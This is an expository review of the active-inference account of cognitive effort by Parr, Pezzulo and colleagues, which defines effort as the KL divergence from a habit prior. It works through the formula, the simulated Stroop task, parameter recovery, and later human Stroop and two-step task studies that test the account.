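# Cognitive effort under active inference in the work of Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and co-authors

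## What is cognitive effort on this account?

Cognitive effort, or mental effort, is the exertion that goes into doing long division in one's head or ignoring a conversation at the next table. In *Cognitive effort and active inference* (2023), the neuroscientists Thomas Parr, Emma Holmes, Karl Friston and Giovanni Pezzulo propose that it is the exertion needed to override a mental habit, and they give an equation for the amount. The further a person's plan departs from what they would do by default, the more effort it takes.

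Parr, Pezzulo and their co-authors suggest that mental effort works like physical effort, except that nobody can see the action. Holding an arm in the air soon becomes tiring, while letting it hang, as arms usually do, takes almost no effort. Similarly, a reader can keep both eyes on the first word of a paragraph while reading the fourth, but this is a strain because attention normally goes where the eyes point.

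In *Understanding mechanisms of voluntary engagement of mental effort using active inference*, Maramotti, Parr and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things that "effort" can mean in ordinary speech: the mental resources that a hard task draws on automatically, the deliberate decision to try harder, and the feeling of strain. They call the 2023 definition an "operationalization", a way of making effort measurable, and accept that it will not suit every use of the word.

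Researchers also disagree about why effort is costly, according to *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* (Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, 2026), which compares three kinds of explanation. One is that tasks share limited mental resources, so working on one means giving up another. Another is that the brain's wiring makes some patterns of activity take a lot of energy to reach and sustain. The third is that the cost is informational and lies in how much a person has to revise prior beliefs in order to act. The 2023 definition is of this third kind.

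### The Stroop task

Parr and colleagues test their idea on the Stroop task, which J. R. Stroop published in 1935. Participants see colour words on a screen and have to name the colour of the letters while ignoring the word's meaning. The two match on a congruent trial ("blue" in blue letters) and clash on an incongruent trial ("red" in blue letters), where people answer more slowly, make more mistakes, or both. Literate adults read words all day and almost never name the colour of the letters, so reading is a habit they have to suppress to name the colour. People have much less trouble with the same stimuli when they are told to read the word and ignore the colour.

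The idea that practice explains the difference is old. Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990) built it into an artificial neural network, which they trained more on reading words than on naming colours. Parr and colleagues keep the assumption but model the effect of practice as a belief. The person already expects to read before the instruction comes into play.

### Active inference in brief

That description comes from active inference, a theory in which perception, planning and action all serve to minimise one quantity, variational free energy. Friston developed the theory, and Parr, Pezzulo and Friston set it out in their book *Active Inference*. The theory assumes that the brain has a generative model, a probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world and the agent's own actions produce what the agent observes. Variational free energy is, roughly, the mismatch between this model and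 the observations.

Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2024) explain in *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior* that an agent can reduce the mismatch in two ways. It can revise its beliefs to fit the observations, which is perception, or act so that the observations come to fit its beliefs. Someone who expects to be warm and feels cold can conclude that the heating has failed, or can put on a coat. "Belief" here is a technical term for a probability distribution, which groups of neurons may encode and which the person need not be aware of.

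Planning extends this into the future. A policy is a possible course of action, and the agent holds each policy with some probability. To reach these probabilities it uses the generative model to predict what each policy would lead to, and scores the policy by its expected free energy, G. A lower score is better. Two things raise it:

- risk, which is the distance between the outcomes the agent anticipates and its preferences (C), the outcomes it expects and seeks, written as log probabilities;
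- ambiguity, which is how uncertain the observations would remain even if the agent knew the state of the world.

An agent can therefore favour a policy because it leads to preferred outcomes or because it is informative. In the Stroop task, ambiguity is about the same for every policy, so only the first reason applies, and the preferred outcome is a correct response.

The habit prior, P_E, is the probability of each policy before the agent considers the present context and its goals. A theory that defines effort as departure from a default needs this prior to specify the default. Some active inference models don't need one, and *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) omits it as inessential to its purposes.

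The policies in the Stroop model are also mental actions, which change the agent's beliefs but have no direct effect on the world, as when a person shifts attention without moving their eyes. The agent must decide whether the word or the colour will determine its answer. It then speaks the answer, which is a separate, overt action.

### From a default to an equation

The link between effort and departure from a default comes from Zénon, Solopchuk and Pezzulo (2019). They argued that the effort of thinking depends on how much information a person needs to update prior knowledge and solve the task. This would help to explain why unfamiliar tasks and doing two things at once are tiring. Their argument draws on statistics, where a model's accuracy trades off against its complexity, meaning how far one has to move from prior beliefs to explain the data. When the prior belief concerns a default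 policy, effort is the complexity incurred by departing from that policy.

Pezzulo is an author of both papers. The later one adds a complete quantitative model, which generates choices, reaction times and simulated brain signals for an artificial participant. A researcher can also use the model to estimate a person's habits and preferences from their answers.

Carrying the idea over to planning took one adjustment. Complexity normally compares beliefs before and after some evidence arrives, and a plan concerns evidence that has not arrived yet. Parr and colleagues let anticipated observations stand in for actual ones, by way of expected free energy. Their definition then reads:

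P_E = softmax(−E)

P_G = softmax(−G − E)

ξ = D_KL[P_G ‖ P_E]

E holds one number for each policy, and a larger number means a less habitual policy. The softmax function turns such numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. P_G, the context-sensitive beliefs, gives the probability of each policy once the agent has combined habit with expected free energy. ξ (xi) is cognitive effort. D_KL is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero when they are identical. Here it is the average over policies, weighted by P_G, of the natural logarithm of P_G divided by P_E. Its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

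E appears in both of the first two lines, so P_G describes a compromise between the agent's habit and its goals, rather than what the agent would do if only its goals mattered. ξ measures how far the agent's beliefs actually move.

The divergence also splits into two terms:

ξ = (average of ln P_G) − (average of ln P_E), with both averages weighted by P_G

The average of ln P_G measures the agent's confidence in its plan. It is zero when the agent is certain and falls below zero as the agent becomes less certain. The negative average of ln P_E measures how improbable the plan is under habit, and Parr and colleagues call this term cognitive demand. Effort is therefore greatest when an agent is confident in a plan it would hardly ever follow out of habit, and uncertainty about the plan lowers effort.

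Nats measure information, and relating them to energy requires a further argument. Otto and colleagues point out that the brain may use more energy for one kind of belief change than for another, even when the KL divergence is the same.

### A worked example

The following numbers come from applying the formula to a single choice between two policies, reading the word and naming the colour. The strengths of habit and preference are taken from the paper's main Stroop simulation. Habit gives reading a probability of 85% and naming the colour 15%. A correct response has a log preference of 1 and an incorrect response −1.

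Suppose the instruction is to name the colour, and the agent is sure that doing so is correct and that reading is not. The expected free energy of naming is then two units lower than that of reading, so the agent's goals favour naming by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Because of the way softmax works, combining habit with goals comes down to multiplying odds. Habit alone puts the odds of naming at 0.15 to 0.85, or about 0.18 to 1. Multiplied by 7.4 they become 1.3 to 1, which is a probability of 56.6%. The effort is

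0.566 × ln(0.566 / 0.15) + 0.434 × ln(0.434 / 0.85) ≈ 0.75 − 0.29 = 0.46 nats.

The same figure is the sum of confidence (−0.68) and demand (1.14). The agent is almost as uncertain as it could be between two policies, so the effort is well below the demand.

The table varies the habit and the goal.

| Habit of reading | What the goals favour | Probability of naming the colour | Effort (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
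| 85% | naming, by e² | 57% | 0.46 |
| 85% | reading, by e² | 2% | 0.09 |
| 85% | neither | 15% | 0 |
| 85% | naming, by e⁴ (about 55) | 91% | 1.42 |
| 50% | naming, by e² | 88% | 0.33 |
| 99% | naming, by e² | 7% | 0.08 |
| 99% | naming, by e⁴ | 36% | 0.99 |

Naming the colour takes about five times as much effort as reading the word, although the goal is equally strong in both cases. A stronger goal increases the effort, up to a limit. In a choice of this kind, the limit for overriding an 85% habit is −ln 0.15, or about 1.90 nats, which is the effort of an agent that is certain to name the colour. For a 99% habit the limit is 4.61 nats, but the agent needs a far stronger goal to get near it.

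### Apathy, strong habits and close calls

An agent that doesn't care about the outcome makes no effort, whatever its habits. Parr and colleagues connect this with apathy, and with tasks where a correct answer brings almost no reward. An agent with a very strong habit also makes little effort. With a 99% reading habit and a goal of ordinary strength, effort drops to 0.08 nats, because the goal barely shifts the agent's beliefs and the agent keeps reading.

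These two agents behave much alike, since both read the word when they should name the colour, but they would respond differently to help. Giving the agent with the 99% habit a stronger reason to be correct raises its effort from 0.08 to 0.99 nats, and it then names the colour about a third of the time. Weakening the indifferent agent's habit would change what it does but leave its effort at zero. The distinction could matter in the clinic, because Parr and colleagues note that apathy is common to several neurological syndromes and that trouble suppressing impulses is a feature of tic disorders.

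ξ measures the effort an agent deploys, which can be much less than the task demands. If a smoker struggles all evening and then lights up, most people would say that he has made an effort, but under this definition the effort was small if his beliefs about what to do never moved far from the habit. For the same reason, effort does not rise steadily with the strength of the opposing habit. With goals that favour naming by a factor of e², it rises from 0.33 nats when there is no habit to a peak of about 0.47 when the reading habit is around 80%, and then falls.

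The 0.33 is odd because an agent that leans neither way has no habit to override, yet the formula still assigns effort to its decision. The 0.09 nats for reading the word on request also comes from a change of belief. Habit and goal agree, but the goal raises the probability of the plan from 85% to 98%. With this habit, the effort when the two agree is always small, at most −ln 0.85, or about 0.16 nats. Going against a habit takes much more effort, but since the equation measures these other changes of belief too, "overriding a habit" is a slightly loose description of it. Parr and colleagues come closer when they describe effort as the degree to which people have to "change our mind" about how to behave once they consider the consequences.

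A more serious difficulty arises when two options are about equally good. In *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*, Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025) derive two predictions from the formula. Effort should be high when habit and expected free energy favour different policies, and minimal when the policies have similar expected free energies, regardless of habit. Their own model, in which evidence for the options accumulates until it reaches a threshold, supports the first prediction but contradicts the second. People tend to take longer to choose between options that are close in value, and researchers often treat slow responses as a sign of effort, though an imperfect one. Yet someone who spent a week weighing two equally attractive job offers and ended with the same beliefs would score near zero, because ξ depends only on initial and final beliefs.

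### The definition they did not choose

Parr and colleagues write of their equation, "There is nothing special about this definition, and others are plausible." They sketch an alternative in which effort would be lowest when habit and goals coincide exactly (E = G) and would increase as the two diverge.

Parr, Pezzulo and co-authors give no formula for effort as the difference between habit and goal, but some consequences of that definition are clear. Reading on request would take no effort if the goal favoured reading exactly as strongly as the habit did, whereas the formula they adopted gives about 0.08 nats in that case. A smoker who struggles and fails would score high, because habit and goal are far apart whatever the smoker ends up doing, and this is closer to ordinary usage. But the adopted definition better handles an indifferent agent with a strong habit. Such an agent would also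 score high on the difference between habit and goal, because its habit favours one action and its goals favour none, yet it is hard to see what effort there is in doing the usual thing when there is no reason not to.

They chose this definition for theoretical reasons. Defining effort as KL divergence from the habit prior keeps it in line with complexity cost, the quantity that Zénon, Solopchuk and Pezzulo had started from, and makes the word's meaning in the model unambiguous. They say it is "ultimately an empirical question" whether this definition or another best matches the effort people feel.

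The 2023 paper's introduction describes effort as the experience of committing to behaviour that diverges from habit, but its equation concerns belief distributions that, according to the paper, may involve no experience at all. Maramotti and colleagues' more modest description of it as an operationalization is easier to defend. The 2023 paper proposes testing the stronger claim about experience by estimating a participant's habits and preferences from their answers, using these to predict how much effort the task should take, and comparing the prediction with how hard the participant found it.

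## What did the simulated Stroop task show?

That comparison needs human participants, but all the data in the 2023 study come from the artificial participant that Parr and colleagues built. A simulation like this can show that the theory is able to produce patterns that psychologists see in people, but not that people produce them in the same way. Some of the patterns also follow directly from what the researchers put into the simulation.

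### A model with two speeds

The model has a slow level and a fast level because some parts of the task stay the same for many trials while others change with every word.

The slow level holds the instruction (read the word or name the colour), the phase of the experiment (hearing the instruction or responding to words) and the response modality (word or colour). Of these, the participant controls only the response modality, through a mental action.

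The fast level covers a single trial. It includes the written word, the colour of the letters, the stage of the trial (viewing, then responding) and whether the chosen modality is correct. It also receives the instruction and the modality from the slow level. At the end of the trial the participant says "red", "green", "blue" or "yellow".

"Correct" means that the modality matches the instruction. The simulated participant's only preference is to be correct. Nobody tells it whether an answer was right, so it must rely on its own belief about whether it was.

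The choice of modality is a matter of degree. In a closely related version of the model, which Maramotti describes in *Mathematical models of cognition*, the word and the colour each receive a weight. The two weights add up to 100%, so attending more to the colour always means attending less to the word. If the word "red" appears in blue letters and the colour has a weight of 70%, the participant expects to say "blue" with a probability of 70% and "red" with a probability of 30%.

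### Answers and reaction times

The main simulation uses the same habit and preferences as the earlier worked example, with an 85% habit of reading and a preference for being correct by a factor of about 7.4.

Another setting, λ, controls how random the answers are. Parr and colleagues set it to ¼, which adds a lot of randomness. An answer that would be 16 times as likely as another at λ = 1 is only twice as likely at λ = ¼. They added this randomness because the model leaves out most of what goes on in a brain, and some of that could affect what a person says.

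Reaction time depends on how certain the participant is about what it will say:

r = ½ exp(H + n)

H is the entropy of the predicted answer, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when only one answer is possible, and n is a small random variation. Without n, a participant who is certain of the answer takes half a second, one who is evenly split between two words takes one second, and one who is evenly split between all four takes two seconds. Earlier active inference studies had timed how long the computer took to run the simulation, which varies from one machine to another.

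Effort (ξ) does not appear in this rule. Two participants with the same 85% reading habit might see the same incongruent word, one 90% sure that it will name the colour and the other 90% sure that it will read the word. They are equally certain, so they respond equally fast. But by the formula for a single choice, naming the colour takes 1.40 nats of effort and reading the word takes 0.01. A slow response in this model indicates uncertainty, which can occur with either high or low effort.

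### What the artificial participant did

The participant first did a short run of each task. It made no errors when reading the words, but two when naming the colours, on the fourth and tenth stimuli. On the fourth, it said "red" when the letters were blue. Both wrong answers were the written word, so they look like lapses into habit rather than random slips.

Both errors also came straight after a correct answer to a congruent trial. The participant has to remember the instruction from trial to trial, and it uses its own answers as evidence of what the instruction was. Saying "blue" to the word "red" in blue letters is strong evidence that the task is to name the colour, but saying "blue" to the word "blue" in blue letters fits both naming the colour and reading the word. The participant is therefore less sure of its task after a congruent trial, and habit has more influence on its next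 answer.

Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people, called the congruency sequence effect. The simulated pattern is the most interesting result because nobody built it into the model, but it is based on only two errors. Parr and colleagues also ran a longer simulation of 64 presentations, for which they report errors by condition but not by what came before each presentation.

In the longer simulation run, the participant was always right except on incongruent trials in the colour-naming task. Reaction times were similar for congruent trials in both tasks, longer for incongruent trials, and longest for incongruent trials where the participant had to name the colour. This is the Stroop effect. The greater difficulty of naming the colour was to be expected, because the authors had given the participant a strong habit of reading.

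People who have to answer very quickly tend to make a few mistakes in every condition. To imitate this, the authors halved λ to ⅛ and weakened the reading habit to about 74%. They chose these settings to bring out the differences between conditions. The simulated participant then made many errors when naming the colour of incongruent words, some when reading incongruent words, and very few on congruent trials. The model is therefore flexible enough to produce more than one realistic pattern, but this is a weaker achievement than predicting the pattern in advance.

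### How much effort did it make?

Parr and colleagues report an effort of about 5.5 nats per decision for reading the word and 7.0 for naming the colour. The theory predicts that naming the colour takes more effort, but both figures are puzzlingly large. With an 85% reading habit, the effort of a single choice cannot exceed 0.16 nats for reading or 1.90 for naming the colour.

The main text of the paper does not explain the difference, and neither does the supplement in which Maramotti and colleagues describe the model again. The reported figures may be sums of the effort from several updates of the participant's beliefs. That would make both figures larger, but at these settings naming the colour should still take about five times as much effort as reading the word, and the reported figures differ by only about a quarter. The paper's code, DEMO_MDP_Stroop.m, should show how the figures were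 calculated. Until that is checked, it is safest to rely only on which of the two figures is larger.

The effort was the same for congruent and incongruent trials. This makes sense because ξ concerns the participant's plan to attend to the word or to the colour, and the instruction determines which plan is correct, whether or not the word and colour match. Congruent trials are easier to get right because either plan leads to the same answer.

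Experiments have found that people dislike incongruent trials more, which seems to conflict with this. Parr and colleagues reply that disliking something is different from finding it effortful. If the simulated participant could choose which kind of trial to see, it would avoid incongruent ones because it is less likely to answer them correctly. In the theory, this avoidance comes from expected free energy and doesn't require a difference in ξ. Parr and colleagues accept that people may find it hard to tell dislike from effort. Their reply is therefore difficult to test with ratings alone, since a person who reports more effort on incongruent trials might be reporting dislike.

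### Simulated brain signals

The model also produces a simulated recording of brain activity. Parr and colleagues treat each belief as the average firing rate of a group of neurons, and the speed at which the belief changes as the electrical signal the group would produce. In the colour-naming task, this signal was larger on congruent than on incongruent trials, as some studies have found in people. It was larger still when the simulated participant made an error, which resembles a known brain response to mistakes.

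Parr, Pezzulo and co-authors treat the size of the signal as related to effort. Their results make this doubtful, at least for the comparison they show, because the signal differed between congruent and incongruent trials but ξ did not.

They also suggest that the model's habits might depend on the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and its preferences on the prefrontal cortex. Damage to the basal ganglia might change how strongly a patient is inclined to read the word, while a patient with prefrontal damage might seem not to care about being correct. The simulation does not test any of this, and the authors write that the anatomy "may or may not be a good hypothesis".

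### Twenty-five artificial participants

So far, the artificial participant had one habit and one set of preferences. To see how individual differences might affect behaviour, Parr and colleagues simulated 25 participants who all named the colours of the same sequence of words. The participants differed in two numbers. The demand parameter, e, scales the strength of the reading habit, and the motivation parameter, c, scales the preference for being correct:

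preferences = exp(c) × (1 for correct, −1 for incorrect)

habit = exp(e) × (0.85 for reading, −0.85 for naming)

Both lines give log probabilities before normalisation. Setting c and e to zero gives the participant in the main simulation. According to Maramotti and colleagues, c and e ranged from −0.25 to 0.25. Across that range, the reading habit varied from about 79% to 90%, and the preference for being correct varied from a factor of about 4.7 to 13.

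Accuracy fell as the habit became stronger and rose as motivation increased. The effect of habit on reaction time depended on motivation. When motivation was low, participants with a stronger habit were faster and less accurate, because they were confident in their plan to say the written word. Participants with a weaker habit were undecided between the two answers, so they took longer but were right more often.

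This is a speed–accuracy trade-off, which is common in experiments with people. As motivation increased, the trade-off weakened and then disappeared. The authors point to an experiment in which rewarding people for correct responses also disrupted the trade-off. When Maramotti and colleagues repeated the simulation, they found that a stronger habit made highly motivated participants slightly slower and slightly less accurate. A habit no longer gives such a participant confidence, because it conflicts with the answer the participant already wants to give.

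The simulated trade-off between speed and accuracy appears only between artificial participants with different habits, none of whom was trying to hurry. It differs somewhat from the familiar one, in which people usually become less accurate when they try to hurry. The model therefore offers an explanation of why some people are faster and less accurate than others, but this simulation doesn't show what happens when one person decides to speed up.

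### Working backwards from behaviour

To use the theory, a researcher has to infer a person's habits and motivation from their answers and reaction times. Parr and colleagues tested this by fitting the model to the data from the 25 artificial participants and comparing the estimates of c and e with the true values.

They estimated motivation well but the habit poorly. The true value of the habit usually lay outside the 90% credible interval, the range estimated to contain it with 90% probability. The estimates still ranked the participants correctly from weakest habit to strongest. The most reliable estimate was of the difference between c and e.

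This is because a stronger habit and a stronger motivation largely offset each other. The table applies the formulas to a single choice, so it does not show the accuracy of the simulated participants, whose beliefs also change from trial to trial.

| Motivation (c) | Demand (e) | Habit of reading | Probability of naming the colour | Effort (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | −0.25 | 79% | 56% | 0.29 |
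| 0 | 0 | 85% | 57% | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 90% | 60% | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 79% | 78% | 0.73 |
| −0.25 | 0.25 | 90% | 35% | 0.22 |

In the first three rows, c and e are equal and the probability of naming the colour hardly changes, so these participants would be hard to tell apart from their answers alone.

Parr and colleagues conclude that a single number, motivation relative to demand, may be enough to describe how a person performs on the Stroop task, but it is not enough to calculate effort. The participant in the third row exerts two and a half times as much effort as the one in the first, although the difference between c and e is zero for both. To calculate ξ for a real person, a researcher needs the strength of the habit itself, which this test recovered worst.

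It is also hard to estimate c and e for participants who make no errors. Once someone is motivated enough to answer every trial correctly, more motivation or a weaker habit leaves the answers unchanged, so the answers fit a wide range of values equally well. Small changes to c or e were enough to bring the artificial participants to 100% accuracy, and Parr, Pezzulo and their co-authors assume that the task is only useful for estimating these parameters when people make at least some mistakes. Reaction times might sometimes help to distinguish between people who never make mistakes, but a participant who is already certain of the answer can't become any faster under the rule.

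This was also a favourable test, because the same model was used to generate and interpret the data. A real person's answers will depend on things the model leaves out.

### Are answers more useful than reaction times?

Parr and colleagues also fitted the model to the answers alone and to the reaction times alone. For each fit they calculated the information gain, which is the KL divergence between their beliefs about c and e before and after seeing the data.

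| Data used | Smallest gain (nats) | Largest gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 11.73 | 64.72 |
| Reaction times only | 0.28 | 9.19 |
| Both | 0.69 | 18.73 |

They conclude that answers and reaction times are both useful, but that answers are the better choice if a researcher can have only one. Yet answers alone gave a larger information gain than the two together. They write that this happened for "many" participants, but in their table it happened for all 25. They explain that information gains of this kind do not simply add up.

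Another possible explanation is that the answers alone led to badly wrong estimates for this participant, and adding the reaction times brought them closer to the truth. The KL divergence measures how far an estimate has moved, whether or not it has moved towards the truth. The starting belief was that c and e were close to zero, with a variance of 1/126. From there, greater certainty alone could not plausibly produce a gain of 64.72 nats. The estimates must also have moved nearly one unit away from zero, although none of the true values was more than 0.25 from it.

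The same table also lists four participants with different habits and motivation but the same gain from answers alone, 11.73 nats. They probably gave identical answers throughout, in which case they could be told apart only by their reaction times.

Reaction times were more useful in the work of Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, who studied a different task, in which people make two choices in a row to win money. They took reaction times from their evidence-accumulation model, and they too tested their method on simulated data. When they fitted the fullest version of their model to choices alone, the correlation between true and recovered values was above 0.6 for only one parameter. When they included reaction times, it rose above 0.84 for the strength of habit and was above 0.9 for several other parameters.

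## Does the account fit how people perform and how effort feels?

Two studies have since compared the theory with data from people. In one, volunteers did the Stroop task and rated how hard they had worked. The other tested a rival idea about where effort comes from. The 2023 paper had proposed comparing predicted effort with felt effort, but neither study did this.

### Trying hard and taking it easy

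Maramotti and colleagues recruited 20 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 43. Each did 384 Stroop trials in four runs of 96, pressing one of four buttons to answer, with no time limit. In each run they named colours in half the trials and read words in the other half. The new element was an instruction to work "with maximum exertion" or "as relaxed as possible" in alternate runs. It concerned their attitude to the task and did not ask for faster or more accurate answers.

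| Task | Words | Maximum exertion | As relaxed as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the colour | congruent | 592 ms, 98.2% correct | 694 ms, 98.0% correct |
| Name the colour | incongruent | 717 ms, 95.7% correct | 859 ms, 94.0% correct |
| Read the word | congruent | 609 ms, 98.4% correct | 699 ms, 98.0% correct |
| Read the word | incongruent | 706 ms, 96.8% correct | 806 ms, 96.7% correct |

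When participants tried hard, they were faster in every condition and no less accurate. Most of the gain had little to do with overriding the habit of reading. When naming colours, they sped up by about 100 ms even on congruent words, where reading gives the right answer anyway. They sped up by 142 ms on incongruent words, so only about 40 ms of that gain is specific to the conflict between word and colour.

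An analysis of median times in the supplement by Maramotti and colleagues gives a similar figure. In colour naming, the extra time that incongruent words took fell from 146 ms to 103 ms when people tried hard. In word reading it fell from 83 ms to 71 ms, which could easily be chance. Maramotti and colleagues conclude that effort reduced the Stroop effect only in colour naming. One would expect this from the theory, since the reading habit gets in the way of naming colours. But the reduction did not differ significantly between the two tasks (p = 0.29).

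Participants' reading habit also seems to have been weak, which makes the experiment a fairly mild test of a theory about overriding habits. Overall, they were not reliably slower at naming colours than at reading words. This may be because they responded by pressing buttons, and literate adults have read words all their lives but have hardly ever pressed a button for one. Maramotti and colleagues started from an assumed reading habit of 65%, instead of the 85% in the 2023 simulation, because incongruent words slowed their participants less than they had slowed the simulated one.

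### More motivation or less habit?

In the model, a person can try harder by caring more about being correct, which raises the motivation parameter, c, or by weakening the habit of reading, which lowers the demand parameter, e. To find out which happens, Maramotti and colleagues fitted the model twice for each participant, once to the runs with maximum exertion and once to the relaxed runs. They then compared four explanations of the difference between the two.

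| What changes when people try harder | Posterior probability |
|---|---|
| Both c and e | 65.3% |
| Only c | 34.7% |
| Only e | negligible |
| Neither | negligible |

Summed across the rows, the probability that c changed is close to 100%, and the probability that e changed is about 65%. The researchers had set a threshold of 90%, which only c passed. They conclude in the abstract that voluntary effort works mainly through greater motivation for accuracy, not by directly inhibiting the habit. They find this plausible because people may have no direct control over the strength of a habit, or may need much longer than one run to change it.

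The conclusion about c is well supported if the model is right, but the one about e is weaker than the abstract suggests. Missing a 90% threshold does not show that the habit stayed the same. In the most probable of the four explanations, both parameters change, and this is nearly twice as probable as a change in c alone. Maramotti and colleagues also accept that some individuals may try harder by changing the habit.

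All four explanations concern only c and e. The model has two other parameters, one for a person's fastest possible response and one for the randomness of their answers. The general speed-up of about 100 ms probably reflects a change in one of these, because c makes little difference on a congruent trial, where both plans lead to the same button. The researchers estimated all four parameters for each condition, so the change in c probably does not just reflect this speed-up. Still, people may have tried harder largely by becoming more alert, and the comparison does not address that.

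The fitted model reproduced the average response times well. The researchers also ran a recovery test like the one in 2023, starting from each participant's fitted values. The original and recovered values correlated at 0.90 for c and 0.89 for e, so the method ranks people reliably. It is less precise for individuals. The recovered value of e could be about 0.7 too high or too low, which for a reading habit of 65% means a range of about 57% to 77%.

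What c measures is also uncertain. Maramotti and colleagues write that "motivation" is shorthand for the value of c that best explains a person's behaviour. They did not ask participants how motivated they were or vary motivation separately, for instance by paying for correct answers. They also did not include a run without any instruction about effort, so trying hard may have raised c above its usual level, or relaxing may have lowered it. They left out neutral items such as "XXXX" in coloured letters, which would have shown whether effort reduces the harm from incongruent words or changes the help from congruent ones.

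A brain-imaging study of a similar task by Khachouf and colleagues (2017) offers some indirect support for the role of motivation. When people prepared to exert themselves, activity increased in the dorsomedial striatum, a part of the basal ganglia that other research links to goal-directed behaviour. Activity did not change significantly in the dorsolateral striatum, which researchers link to habit. Maramotti and colleagues call the connection with c and e speculative.

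### Does the formula match the feeling?

After each run, participants rated the work on six scales from 0 to 10. On average, they rated effort at 6.74 after maximum-exertion runs and 4.83 after relaxed runs. They also reported more mental demand (6.57 against 5.15) and more time pressure (5.24 against 3.87), although there was no time limit. Ratings of frustration did not differ significantly, which fits the distinction that Parr and colleagues draw between effort and aversion. However, participants may have reported more effort partly because the experimenter had just told them to exert themselves.

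Neither the paper nor its supplement reports a value of ξ, but the formula for a single choice can still show what the theory should predict. The table starts from the study's assumptions (a 65% reading habit and a 7.4-fold preference for being correct) and changes c or e by 0.5, an amount the researchers considered quite plausible before they saw the estimates.

| | Effort of naming the colour (nats) | Effort of reading the word (nats) |
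|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| More motivation (c up by 0.5) | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Weaker habit (e down by 0.5) | 0.39 | 0.27 |

More motivation raises ξ in both tasks. A weaker habit lowers ξ slightly for colour naming and raises it slightly for reading, so the average hardly changes. If people tried harder only by weakening the habit, they would report much more effort while ξ stayed about the same, which would count against the definition. The finding that c rises means that ξ probably changed in the same direction as the ratings, as the definition requires.

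Comparisons between individuals give the account less support. In the supplement, effort ratings did not correlate significantly with c or e in either condition. The increase in c from relaxed to hard runs was also nearly uncorrelated with the increase in reported effort (0.06).

Maramotti and colleagues were not surprised, since self-reports rarely correlate with measures of behaviour. They also point out that each rating covered a whole run, which mixed the two tasks. A weak reading habit makes colour naming easier but word reading harder, so its effects on the rating could cancel out. This is a good explanation for e but not for c, because more motivation should mean more effort in both tasks. The small sample is a better explanation for c, since with 20 people a true correlation of 0.4 could easily produce an observed value of 0.06.

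Each rating covers a whole run, which mixes both tasks and both kinds of word, so the ratings also cannot test two predictions of the 2023 definition. The simplest is that naming colours feels more effortful than reading words. The more surprising one is that congruent and incongruent words take equal effort. A rating after each block of 24 words would test the first. Testing the second would require blocks made up entirely of congruent or entirely of incongruent words, though people might adjust to what they expect to see in such blocks. The study's data are public, so anyone could also calculate ξ for each participant from the existing estimates.

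There is more evidence on felt effort from other tasks, but it does not favor this theory over its rivals. Otto and colleagues discuss the N-back task, in which people see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. As N increases, people rate the task as more effortful, and they will give up money or even accept physical pain to avoid the hardest versions. To see whether an informational cost could explain this, the reviewers trained small artificial neural networks on the 1-back and 2-back tasks. The KL divergence between the network's activity before and after each letter was larger for 2-back. However, so were the costs predicted by the two rival theories, one based on shared mental resources and the other on the brain's wiring. Another limitation is that the simulation measured changes in network activity, whereas ξ concerns beliefs about what to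 do.

Otto and colleagues report another result that is hard for some informational theories to explain. People would rather do a memory task in which they often have to update what they are holding in mind than one in which they have to hold it for longer. If effort came only from changing beliefs, holding on should be easier. ξ could explain this preference better than a measure of the latest update, because it measures the distance from a default. When an agent keeps to an unusual plan, it stays far from its default, so ξ stays high. To apply this to memory, though, someone would have to build a model in which letting go of the information is the habit.

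### Close choices in the two-step task

Garrido-Pérez and colleagues studied effort through reaction times, reanalysing data on the two-step task that Feher da Silva and Hare had published in 2020. In this task, the participant first chooses between two options. One usually (70% of the time) leads to one place, and the other usually leads to a second place. At either place, the participant chooses between two more options, each of which may pay money. The chances of payment drift over time, so participants have to keep learning. The researchers excluded one participant who had missed or rushed 44% of the trials, which left 23.

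In their drift-diffusion model, which is built on active inference, evidence builds up faster when the options differ more in value. Value here means expected free energy, corrected for habit in the first choice, where people tend to repeat what they did last time. The model assumes no habit in the second choice.

This gives the same explanation for slow responses when people act against a habit and when they choose between options of similar value. In the earlier Stroop example, the goal favours naming the colour by 2 units and an 85% habit favours reading by about 1.7. The difference is only 0.3, so the model predicts a slow response. When the task is to read, habit and goal add up to 3.7, so it predicts a fast one. It also predicts a slow response when two options have equal value and there is no habit, because no difference moves the evidence towards either option.

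As predicted, people made their second choices more slowly when the options were close in value and faster when one was clearly better. The predicted effect was nearly absent for the first choices, although people still tended to choose the better option more often when the difference in value was larger.

Garrido-Pérez and colleagues consider several explanations:

- Participants had two seconds to respond, and the analysis left out trials on which they took longer. This removed the slowest responses, but the second choice had the same limit.
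- A strong habit of repeating the last choice could make most first choices fast. The data showed this clearly for only one participant.
- Some of the effort of the first choice may go into thinking through what could follow, which the model does not time. With only four branches to consider, there is not much to think through.
- Participants had 3.2 to 3.8 seconds between the end of one trial and the start of the next, so they may have made up their minds before the options appeared. The gap before the second choice was only two seconds.

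The researchers favour the last of these explanations. It would also explain why first choices were faster on average than second choices, even though first choices should require more planning. They propose testing it by shortening the gap, but until then it remains a reasonable guess. The missing effect matters because their model includes a habit only in the first choice. Their positive result concerns close decisions without a habit, so the study offers little evidence about what happens when people override a habit.

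### Is a slow choice an effortful one?

The second choices are the basis of their objection to the 2023 definition. If neither option is habitual, the formula reduces to

ξ = ln 2 − H

where H is the entropy of the choice. A perfect tie therefore scores zero, as they object, and the easiest choices score highest. The last column of the table applies the 2023 rule for reaction times, without its random variation, to the same choices.

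| Probability of choosing the better option | Effort (nats) | Reaction time under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 s |
| 70% | 0.08 | 0.92 s |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.69 s |
| 99% | 0.64 | 0.53 s |

If slow responses are a sign of effort, the results in the second column are the opposite of what the 2023 definition predicts. The third column suggests a reply, because reaction time in the model of Parr and colleagues depends on uncertainty and not on ξ. The model therefore also predicts slow responses when two options are close. The second-stage results count against the 2023 definition only if we also assume that slower choices take more effort.

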